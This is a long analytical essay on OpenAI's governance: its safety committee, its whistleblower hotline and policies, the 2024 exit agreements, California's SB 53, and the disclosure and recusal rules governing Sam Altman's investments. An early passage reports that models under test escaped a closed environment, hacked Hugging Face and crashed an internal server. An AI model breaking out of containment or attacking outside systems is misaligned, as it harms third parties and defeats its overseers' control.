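Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence against this. Besides the two formal requests for delay, he described "many other times" when the committee's questions and requests for data had held up a model. He did not name the models or say how long they were delayed, so it is hard to tell whether the delays hurt the company much.

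A much harder case came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain traced the decisions that preceded the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that stopping was "not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

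These look like decisions the committee is supposed to oversee, since its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them. But by September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. It has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

The committee's veto is of little use if the committee does not learn of problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The veto's scope is also unclear because OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter, and Bracy notes that its articles of incorporation do not define the phrase.

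Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial also worried the campaigners. When lawyers asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Because the question was about research staff, his answer may be weak evidence about the committee, but it came from the chair of both boards.

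Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second AI specialist alongside Kolter. He had spent years warning about the dangers of advanced AI. In his 9 September statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's work has so far produced little that outsiders can verify.

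Some employees see the committee as a place to appeal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The committee's published powers do not cover dismissals, but it could reasonably treat fear among safety staff as part of the "safety and security processes and practices" it oversees.

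### What Altman still decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company judges whether a model is safe enough to release. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman, as chief executive, or someone designated in his place decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can then intervene.

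The committee can do more than advise Altman, because he has no vote on it and the October 2025 terms allow it to stop a release he has approved. He can still influence what the committee sees, since company leaders brief it on the evaluations. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, and that the framework did not reflect the committee's power to require safeguards. By then, OpenAI had promised an update in response to the Hugging Face attack.

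OpenAI has also moved away from the single framework that the committee recommended in 2024. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers the new framework a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it largely applies to models OpenAI releases rather than those it uses internally, and does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities. Not For Private Gain worries that the Preparedness Framework may come to matter less because OpenAI faces legal penalties in California for breaking the weaker document.

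The Safety and Security Committee would not normally have power over an OpenAI contract to buy chips or electricity from a company Altman partly owns, unless the contract raised a safety question. The Group's board and its Audit & Risk committee would handle such a deal. Altman sits on the board but cannot sit on that committee. Outsiders do not have the committee's charter, so they cannot tell whether it can block a deal or only advise the board.

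## The whistleblower hotline

Employees are often the first to notice a conflict of interest, and directors can act on one only if they hear about it. In March 2024, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline called Integrity Line. The company has given both March and April as its opening date.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy contains the rules for using the hotline. OpenAI published a three-page version in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who report problems, called the new version the most comprehensive from any leading AI developer in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), though xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published such policies. The group had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old version and judged that the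 new one met eight of them at least partly, but OpenAI told the group that a revision was already under way.

### Who can report, and about what

The 2024 policy covered officers, employees and "extended workers", meaning people who work at OpenAI through another employer. The 2026 policy adds interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI asks extended workers to report concerns to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

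OpenAI's protections against retaliation have an obvious gap in their coverage of former employees. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects AI companies' answers to the AI-risk nonprofit's questions, OpenAI listed only current employees, contractors and self-employed workers as protected. Its 2026 policy also protects former employees in the European Union, where the law requires it, but not elsewhere.

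Staff can report conflicts of interest under both versions. The 2024 version lists violations of the unpublished Conflict of Interest Policy among possible concerns. The 2026 version lists conflicts of interest as a category of misconduct and gives "self-dealing, undisclosed activities, or relationships" as examples. The new wording is a little more useful because an employee can report a hidden relationship without working out which clause it breaks. Neither list includes misleading the board, the old directors' complaint about Altman, but OpenAI presents both lists only as examples.

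In 2024 OpenAI treated worries about launches, research priorities or the company's general direction as complaints about business decisions, and referred them to the teams responsible for those decisions. A complaint that a launch was rushed could therefore have gone back to the team responsible for the launch. The 2026 policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, including failure to follow the Preparedness Framework and gaps in testing. Employees can report these concerns without showing that anyone broke a rule.

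The distinction between misconduct and disagreement matters for complaints about Altman's investments. If he hid a stake in a supplier, that would be misconduct. If he declared the stake and an employee objected only that the contract was a bad deal for OpenAI, the company could treat the complaint as disagreement with a business decision, even though Altman might gain from the contract.

### How a report travels

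Employees who suspect misconduct can go to a manager, human resources, the legal or compliance team, security investigators or the Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports. OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and product discussions, but they can take these concerns to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time.

Compliance now runs the hotline and tracks each report. This partly addresses a criticism in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which argued that the 2024 channels ran through the same legal team that would defend OpenAI against a whistleblower. AIWI welcomed the change but found it unclear how independent Compliance is from the lawyers, human resources and executives.

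OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Investigators can send questions through the hotline, and the reporter can answer or ignore them without giving a name. The answers can add detail, which matters because OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report. But these technical protections don't help much if only a few people know about a deal, because the company could guess which of them reported it.

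The 2026 revision also dropped OpenAI's 2024 ban on personnel trying to find out who had made an anonymous report through the line. Identifying a reporter to punish them would still break the rule against retaliation, but it is less clear whether doing so for another reason would break any rule.

The 2024 policy had no deadlines. Under the 2026 policy, a misconduct report goes through these steps:

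1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal.
3. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources or others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
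5. OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances, and tells them when it has resolved the matter.
6. For some concerns, including retaliation, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

Safety concerns follow a looser process, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. Compliance consults experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or escalate it to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The person who raised the concern has no stated right to appeal the result.

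OpenAI's wording about the audit committee has become weaker. In 2024 the company had a process for escalating "certain categories of concerns directly to the Audit Committee", but it did not name the categories. In 2026 it "may also notify" the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. OpenAI may still have a list of cases that must go to directors, but an employee reading the policy would conclude that managers decide which cases do.

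### What protects the reporter

OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, helps someone else report or takes part in an investigation. The 2026 policy defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so a reporter who turns out to be wrong is still protected. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and subtler punishments such as isolating someone. Anyone who retaliates can lose their job.

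The remedies for a victim of retaliation are less clear. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy set out consequences for people who retaliate, but it did not claim to have a documented procedure for investigating retaliation or specific remedies such as reinstatement. The 2026 policy adds neither. American companies can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, and AIWI points out that OpenAI's promise may not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires. According to Transformer's article, staff who lose their jobs can also lose lucrative future payouts.

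### A report about the chief executive

The most important test of the March 2024 reforms is a hypothetical case in which an employee in purchasing suspects that Altman has an undeclared stake in a company and is steering a contract towards it.

The report would go to Compliance, and OpenAI would check for conflicts of interest before assigning it, which should exclude an investigator with a personal interest in the contract. But the usual investigating teams all work for a company that Altman runs, and the policy does not send reports about him to anyone else. The investigator would have to agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager". For a chief executive, that could only sensibly mean the board, but the policy does not specify this, and notifying the audit committee is optional. The policy does not prevent Altman from learning about the report. AIWI said it could not find a separate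 process for allegations against senior leaders.

OpenAI gave a more reassuring account in the 2025 survey. It said that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval, that staff could report to a director or a board committee, and that the board or its audit committee shared responsibility for overseeing the function. These would be real safeguards in the purchasing case, but neither published policy lists a director or board committee as a place to report misconduct. The account also fits poorly with another of OpenAI's answers. Asked what technical expertise investigators could draw on, it selected only the company's own AI experts and not the option of paying for outside ones. The safeguards may exist in internal documents, but an employee deciding whether to accuse the chief executive would want to see them in the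 policy.

The clearest way for OpenAI's staff to bypass management is to report outside the company. They can report to government agencies without telling OpenAI first, and the 2026 policy refers them to the SEC and to the California Attorney General's hotline, which takes reports of "violations of fiduciary responsibility". The attorney general already oversees OpenAI's nonprofit, so that office is well placed to examine a claim that Altman put his own interests ahead of the mission.

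Companies with listed shares have to meet a stricter standard for complaints about accounting, internal controls and auditing. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, a rule that Congress required in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, bars stock exchanges from listing a company whose audit committee does not meet certain requirements. Mondaq's *SEC adopts standards relating to listed company audit committees* explains that the committee must establish procedures for handling these complaints. It must also give employees a way to submit such concerns confidentially and anonymously.

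The main difference is who controls the channel. In a listed company, independent directors are responsible for the procedures, even if staff do the daily work. At OpenAI, Compliance manages the line, and the directors may not hear about a report. The SEC rule would not cover every conflict of interest, but it could cover the purchasing case, because companies generally have to disclose important related-party transactions in their accounts. The rule does not yet apply to OpenAI, and would only if the company completed the share sale it began preparing for in 2026.

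### The exit agreements of 2024

On 17 May 2024, about ten weeks after the board announced the hotline, Willison (2024) quoted a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement. It contained a non-disparagement clause that barred former employees for life from criticising the company. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper estimated was likely worth millions of dollars.

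The hotline lets current staff report concerns inside the company, so it does not help much against a clause that silenced people after they left, when they might otherwise have been freest to talk. The new board announced its governance improvements in March without removing the clause. OpenAI removed it in May, after Vox's report.

The dispute then moved to the SEC, which has a rule against obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law to it. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described a letter of 1 July 2024 to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers. Their law firm called the agreements illegal in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

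- had non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- required the company's consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities
- made staff keep the agreements themselves confidential
- made them give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers

These are claims by lawyers for one side, not findings by the SEC. If they are accurate, the agreements went well beyond protecting OpenAI's reputation and also restricted what staff could tell the government. The lawyers argued that the SEC should act even if OpenAI had already changed its terms, so that other AI companies would take notice.

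Within weeks, in a letter dated 22 July, five US senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked OpenAI to drop any other terms it could use to punish critics, such as the power to stop them selling shares in tender offers (organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash). The senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to provide whistleblower channels and ban retaliation, and asked whether it did the same and to whom its own channels reported.

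Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He cited the Integrity Line and said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees in May. According to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), the one exception was where OpenAI and an employee had agreed not to disparage each other.

The next day Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican with a long record on whistleblower issues, asked for the revised agreements. Grassley (2024) also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed them to. This was a good test of the whistleblowers' claim about consent, because such requests would show that staff thought they needed permission. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI's policy protected the right to raise issues with any government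 agency, according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

On 8 August Senator Warren's office (2024) published the letter that came closest to addressing Altman's investments. In it, Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan argued that OpenAI needed strong whistleblower protection partly because of his "numerous reported conflicts of interest". They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had happened as a result and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it. They also requested, by 22 August, the new conflicts policy and a list of any audit committee investigations into Altman's conflicts.

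OpenAI had changed some of its terms by then, and it published the Raising Concerns Policy two months later. Some restrictions remain. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, though not internal reports or reports to regulators, and that it still had mutual non-disparagement agreements in specific cases. When it published the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that current and former employees still could not reveal trade secrets except through legally protected disclosures. Someone who takes a concern about Altman to a journalist therefore has much less protection than someone who takes it to the SEC.

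### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, a California law, *SB 53*, has also protected some OpenAI staff. It bans developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against "covered employees" who make certain reports, and from using contracts to prevent those reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and causing deaths.

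The law covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency and safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only harm that the model contributes to by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

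In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin objected that the law's thresholds are unprecedented and would exclude many people with valid concerns. The objection to who is covered is strong, since contractors and most ordinary employees fall outside the definition. The objection to the harm threshold is weaker. An employee has to show a reasonable belief in a risk, not that a disaster has happened, and no harm threshold applies to reports that a large developer has broken its own published safety framework.

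Covered employees have fairly strong protection. An employee who sues must show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while a case continues and require a losing company to pay the employee's legal fees, though Luskin notes that the law does not specify compensation such as back pay.

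SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, send whistleblowers monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Developers do not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the whistleblower has accused. If a safety researcher accused Altman of overriding the company's safety framework, OpenAI would have to tell the other directors but not him, although the law does not expressly forbid telling him. OpenAI's policy contains no equivalent rule, and AIWI also found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports or yearly notices of employees' rights. OpenAI may still do these things in practice.

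None of this would help the employee in purchasing. That person is unlikely to be a covered employee, and a hidden stake in a supplier is not a catastrophic risk. SB 53 leaves California's older whistleblower law in place for everyone else, but that law mainly protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. An employee might have trouble relying on it if Altman had broken only an internal conflict-of-interest rule.

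### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety, according to Huo's (2026) NPR report, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

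*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with two co-authors, gives more detail. Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch leads AIWI and openly sides with whistleblowers, but AIWI had praised OpenAI's policy in January.

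OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. Even if the researchers are right, the published protections might not have covered them. The Raising Concerns Policy protects internal reports and reports to public authorities, and SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Neither list includes private safety evaluators. The dispute is weak evidence about the hotline. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 31 October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

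### Has anyone used it?

OpenAI does not appear to have published any figures on the hotline's use, and it has not publicly answered the questions Warren and Trahan asked in August 2024. AIWI found no commitment in the 2026 policy to measure how well the system works or to report on it to the board, staff or public.

The number of reports about executives, how many of those reached directors, how often investigators upheld them and whether the reporters still worked at OpenAI a year later would be more useful than a total count. A low total could mean that OpenAI has few problems or that staff do not trust the line, while a high one could mean that staff trust it or that the company is in trouble. Companies can publish these more detailed figures without identifying anyone, although a very small number of reports about executives might need more care. Without such figures, outsiders cannot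 tell whether anyone has ever used the hotline to report one of Altman's conflicts, or whether the audit committee would have heard about it.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report on the disclosures that covered employees make under SB 53. The report will anonymise and combine the disclosures, so it may not show which ones concern OpenAI. It will also leave out complaints about conflicts of interest unless they involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI rules.

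## The conflict of interest policy and how recusal works

Anyone investigating a complaint about Altman's investments would have to judge his conduct by OpenAI's Conflict of Interest Policy, which OpenAI keeps private. In its March 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised only to strengthen the policy. Most of what outsiders have learned since comes from the nonprofit's tax returns and Altman's testimony in May 2026.

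### What the tax returns reveal

American charities file a public yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. One question on the form is how the charity monitors compliance with its conflict of interest policy. In its returns for 2021 and 2023, OpenAI wrote that its Secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions. It described no other check.

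The answer changed in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the first to cover the reforms. In that return, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, the nonprofit reported that directors and officers must disclose any potential conflicts, and that every year they must confirm they are complying with the policy and complete a disclosure form. The audit committee oversees the policy's administration, as newspapers had reported.

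The yearly disclosure requirement is the best public evidence that the board strengthened its conflict of interest policy. A director can ignore a reminder, but a disclosure form leaves a record that others can later check for missing holdings. The change may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI could have required yearly disclosure before 2024 without mentioning it in this answer.

The audit committee's work on conflicts seems to be an addition. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the committee dealt with the outside auditor and the accounts and had no stated role in conflicts. Staff could not serve on it, nor could anyone with a material financial interest in a company doing business with the nonprofit. The bylaws required a committee only in years when the nonprofit's revenue reached $2 million. Revenue in 2024 was $691,271, so the original rules would not have required the audit committee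 that the board kept. OpenAI says all the committee's members are independent directors but does not name them.

It is unclear what the committee does with the forms. "Overseeing the administration" of a policy could mean approving every contract with a company Altman partly owns, or checking once a year that everyone has returned their forms.

OpenAI also answered "No" for 2024 when asked whether the nonprofit had done reportable business with its insiders or given any of them an excessive benefit. These answers are weak evidence about Altman's investments because they cover only the nonprofit itself. It spent $7.8 million that year, almost all of it on grants, while its subsidiaries ran the business. *Openai Inc*, the news organisation ProPublica's database page on the nonprofit's returns, flags "conflict of interest transactions" in 2016 and 2017 but in no later year through 2024. The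 flag was absent in 2018, before OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, but since 2019 most of the deals that could raise a conflict have been outside the nonprofit's own accounts.

### A policy the public could once ask to see

Charities must also state on the form whether the public can see their governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements. For years OpenAI offered them to anyone who asked, and its answer for 2021 was "Documents available upon request." When the magazine WIRED asked for them in December 2023, OpenAI refused to provide its conflict policy and said its practice had changed.

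In the returns for 2023 and 2024, the answer changed to "No documents available to the public except as required by law." The law requires charities to let people see their returns and their application for tax exemption, but not their conflict policy. OpenAI had stopped letting people read its old policy by the time the board announced a stronger one in March 2024, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

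OpenAI has good reason to keep the completed disclosure forms private, since they contain details of people's personal finances. The policy itself presumably consists of definitions and procedures, so the same reason does not apply to it. Publishing it would let people check whether Altman's account of his recusals matches what the rules require. Members of Congress have also asked for the policy.

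If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to disclose more about its conflicts of interest. SEC rules require a company to list, in its registration document, transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, and to describe its policies for reviewing them. OpenAI's June 2026 filing was confidential, so the public won't see this description until the company publishes the document.

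### The standard procedure and the law behind it

OpenAI's policy probably resembles those of other organisations, because charities and companies have similar legal reasons to adopt one. The tax code does not require charities to have a conflict policy, as the IRS notes on Form 990, but the IRS publishes a model policy that new charities can copy.

One reason to follow the model is section 4958 of the tax code, which penalises "excess benefit transactions", deals in which a charity gives an insider more than it gets back. If a charity pays its chief executive $10 million for something worth $6 million, the excess is $4 million. The chief executive has to repay the excess and owes a tax of 25% of it, or $1 million. If he does not repay the excess in time, he owes another 200%, or $8 million. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000.

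A charity can protect itself by having people without a conflict approve a deal in advance, using data on comparable deals and recording their reasons at the time. The IRS must then presume that the price was fair unless it has evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI has reported using this method for Altman's pay, and for 2021 it wrote that a committee of disinterested directors had set executives' pay using comparable data. But Altman's pay was only $65,638 in 2024, so it is the least worrying of his possible conflicts.

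Another reason is that Delaware courts look harder at a deal if a director or officer has a personal interest in it. Section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law lets such a deal stand if disinterested directors approve it knowing the facts, if disinterested shareholders do so, or if the deal is fair. Until March 2025, meeting one of these conditions only prevented a court from canceling the deal solely because of the insider's interest. Delaware then amended the section so that a court also cannot award damages against the insider, or block the deal, because of that interest.

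The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. The insider discloses the interest and the material facts of the deal. Under both Delaware law and OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, directors' approval protects a deal only if they knew these facts. Since 2025 the Delaware statute has specified that they include any part the insider played in starting or negotiating the deal.
2. Directors with no stake decide whether there is a conflict, after the insider has left the room. Federal tax regulations count people as conflicted if they gain from a deal, and also if they work under someone who does. Altman's subordinates therefore cannot give the approval that earns the presumption of fairness for a deal that benefits him.
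3. The insider recuses himself. Under the IRS model he can present the deal to the board but has to leave before the others debate it and vote. The tax regulations similarly allow him to answer questions, provided that he is absent for the debate and the vote.
4. The directors compare the terms with the market, using appraisals, rival bids or the prices of similar contracts. Without a comparison they cannot know whether the insider is getting an excess benefit. The IRS model also has them consider whether they could get a better deal from someone unconnected to the organisation.
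5. The disinterested directors vote. Delaware now requires a majority of those serving on the board or on the committee that decides. If Altman were the only interested member of the Group's nine-member board, approval would take five of the other eight votes. A committee of three disinterested directors could approve the deal with two.
6. Someone records the terms, the market data, who took part in the debate and vote, and what the insider did. To earn the tax presumption, the charity must finish the record by its next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later. Directors then cannot invent their reasons after a dispute begins.
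7. The organisation keeps monitoring, usually through yearly disclosure forms. An insider can buy shares in a supplier after the contract is signed, creating a conflict that nobody had considered.

The law is lenient about recusal. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a director with an interest in a deal attend the meeting, argue for the deal, vote on it and count towards the quorum. The deal stands if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith, knowing the facts. It can also stand without their informed approval if it was fair to the nonprofit when the board authorised it. However, the bylaws also require directors and officers to follow OpenAI's conflict policies. Whether Altman has to step aside, and from what, therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's conflict policy, which it has not published.

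### Which company each rule binds

Altman is chief executive of both the Foundation and the business, according to The Mendocino Voice's report of his testimony, so he is an insider at each. The business signs the large contracts for chips, data and power, but not every rule covers it.

| Rule | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of Interest Policy | Binds directors and officers | Probably applies, since staff can report breaches of it, but its scope is not public |
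| Tax on excess benefits | Applies directly | Applies only if the Group's payments count as indirect payments by the Foundation |
| Delaware's section 144 | Applies, without the shareholder vote | Applies |
| 2016 bylaws, where still in force | Apply to the nonprofit's own contracts | Do not apply |

The reach of the tax rule is the hardest to determine. The regulations cover benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls, but they define control as owning more than half of the company's shares, by votes or value. The Foundation appoints all the Group's directors but owns only about 26% of the company. OpenAI could argue that this stake is too small to count as control, and the IRS could argue that the power to appoint directors amounts to most of the votes.

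In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI reported "maintaining control" of its for-profit subsidiaries as a safeguard for its charitable status. It also answered "No" when asked whether it had a "controlled entity" under another part of the tax code, whose ownership test is almost identical to the one for excess benefits. Both answers can be correct, because a charity can hire and fire a company's managers without owning most of it. They predate the Group, but they suggest how OpenAI might defend an overpriced contract with one of Altman's companies.

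The size of Altman's stake in the supplier also matters, because tax law treats a company as an insider in its own right if the charity's insiders and their families hold more than 35% of its voting power. Altman confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of Helion, the fusion company, according to the technology news site GeekWire. His stake is just under the limit, and Brockman's holding might count towards it. If the combined stake is below 35%, the IRS would have to show that an overpayment to Helion benefited Altman indirectly.

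The Foundation would face stricter rules if it were legally a private foundation, a type of charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family. Private foundations are almost entirely barred from doing business with their insiders, even at a fair price. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity despite its new name, so the more lenient excess-benefit rule applies to it.

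Section 144 covers the Group because it is a Delaware corporation, as its charter terms in the agreement with the California Attorney General confirm. But before October 2025, OpenAI did much of its business through limited liability companies, where a private operating agreement mostly determines the managers' duties. Section 144 may therefore not have applied to contracts OpenAI signed in 2024 with companies Altman had invested in. If it didn't, the unpublished policy would have mattered even more.

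In its tax returns, OpenAI promises that its subsidiaries' contracts with the nonprofit must be on arm's-length terms (those that unrelated parties would agree to) or on terms that favour the nonprofit. This is the only promise about fair prices in the returns, and it does not mention the subsidiaries' contracts with suppliers.

### What Altman's recusal covers

At the Musk trial, Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him what recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion had meant in practice. According to GeekWire, Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

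This roughly matches the IRS model, which requires an insider to leave the room during the debate and the vote. He also testified that he knew OpenAI and Helion had made a second agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details, which fits with a real recusal.

A large contract takes months to prepare, though, and his answer covers only two moments in that process. He is still free to propose the deal. When a chief executive suggests a supplier, staff are likely to spend their time on that one and may never study the alternatives. The directors then vote on the option in front of them. The Helion proposal that troubled Zilis came up before she left the board in February 2023, more than a year before the reforms, according to the news site Local News Matters. The amended Delaware statute requires an insider to disclose his part in starting a deal if he wants the directors' approval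 to protect him, but it does not stop him from starting one.

Altman could also vouch for the company. An investor who has followed a startup for years knows more about it than OpenAI's directors do, and if the company has not yet sold any electricity, his confidence might be much of the available evidence. The IRS model policy lets an insider make a presentation before leaving the meeting. Directors can correct for his influence by hiring their own experts, which would be sensible with fusion power anyway, because it is difficult to compare terms with the market when nobody has ever sold the product.

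Information is harder to control. Altman acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, including while he chaired Helion's board. He would have known roughly how much power OpenAI needed, what it was willing to pay and what other suppliers had offered. Even if he passed none of this on, it could have affected the advice he gave Helion. As Helion's chairman, he might also have known about delays or money troubles that OpenAI would want to hear about but that he had a duty to Helion to keep confidential.

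OpenAI's negotiators would still work for Altman even if he stayed out of their meetings, and they would know which result would please him without being told. Disclosure makes this worse in one respect, because the staff who screen contracts for conflicts have to know what he owns. If only the audit committee sees his disclosure form, the staff feel less pressure, but they cannot tell the committee when he has a stake in a supplier.

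Altman's answer also doesn't cover decisions made after a contract is signed, such as whether to extend it, enforce a deadline or renegotiate the price. These decisions can be worth as much to a supplier as the original deal.

The board has made at least one exception to recusal. Altman testified that the directors asked him to help negotiate a $200 million data deal with Reddit, in which he had a large personal stake, because he had the most context. He also said the deal arose from mediation under the threat of legal action. But a chief executive usually has the most context, so the same reason could justify an exception for almost any big contract. It is not public whether the conflict policy allows such exceptions or the directors waived it.

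Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he left so the two companies could explore future partnerships. His departure ended his duties as a Helion director and presumably cut off his routine access to its plans, which helps with the information problem. But he kept his financial stake, and OpenAI's 2016 bylaws treat a stake in another company as a ground for scrutiny separate from a seat on its board.

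### Can recusal work with hundreds of holdings?

Altman has invested in hundreds of startups, and critics can reasonably argue that recusal was never designed for someone like him. It suits an outside director who has one or two conflicts and attends a few meetings a year, whereas a chief executive makes decisions all day. Thorough recusal would keep Altman out of much of OpenAI's energy and computing work, which is a large part of his job, while narrow recusal would leave him with most of his influence.

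Recusal is also hard to apply in practice, because someone has to check each supplier, customer and acquisition target against a list of Altman's holdings that changes with every investment he makes. The check would never catch some decisions that affect his wealth, because they do not involve a contract with a company he owns. Nobody recuses himself from deciding the company's strategy, but OpenAI could launch a product that makes one of his startups more valuable, or drop a supplier that competes with one.

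OpenAI's defenders can reply that disclosure, recusal and independent approval are standard practice, and that Delaware law relies on them for companies of every size. The number of Altman's holdings also makes the problem look bigger than it is, because most of them probably have no dealings with OpenAI or are too small to influence anyone's judgement. The financial disclosures in the Musk case valued his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, of which Helion made up about $1.65 billion. If most of the money is in one company, directors can watch that company closely without tracking hundreds of others.

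The defenders' best point is that Altman does not make the decision. The other directors can refuse any deal, and he testified that OpenAI has never bought or received power from Helion. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Selling startup shares quickly can mean accepting a poor price, and OpenAI has paid Altman so little that its directors might struggle to demand that he sell. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, would do little good at first because Altman would know what he had put into it.

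This reply works for a contract that reaches the directors with the conflict disclosed and with information that did not come only from Altman's staff, but not if he leaves something off the form. Recusal depends on Altman disclosing his conflicts, and the old board said he had not been candid with it, including about the OpenAI Startup Fund. The new directors could rely less on his word by having an outside accountant compare his form with company records and his tax returns. OpenAI has not said whether anyone makes this comparison.

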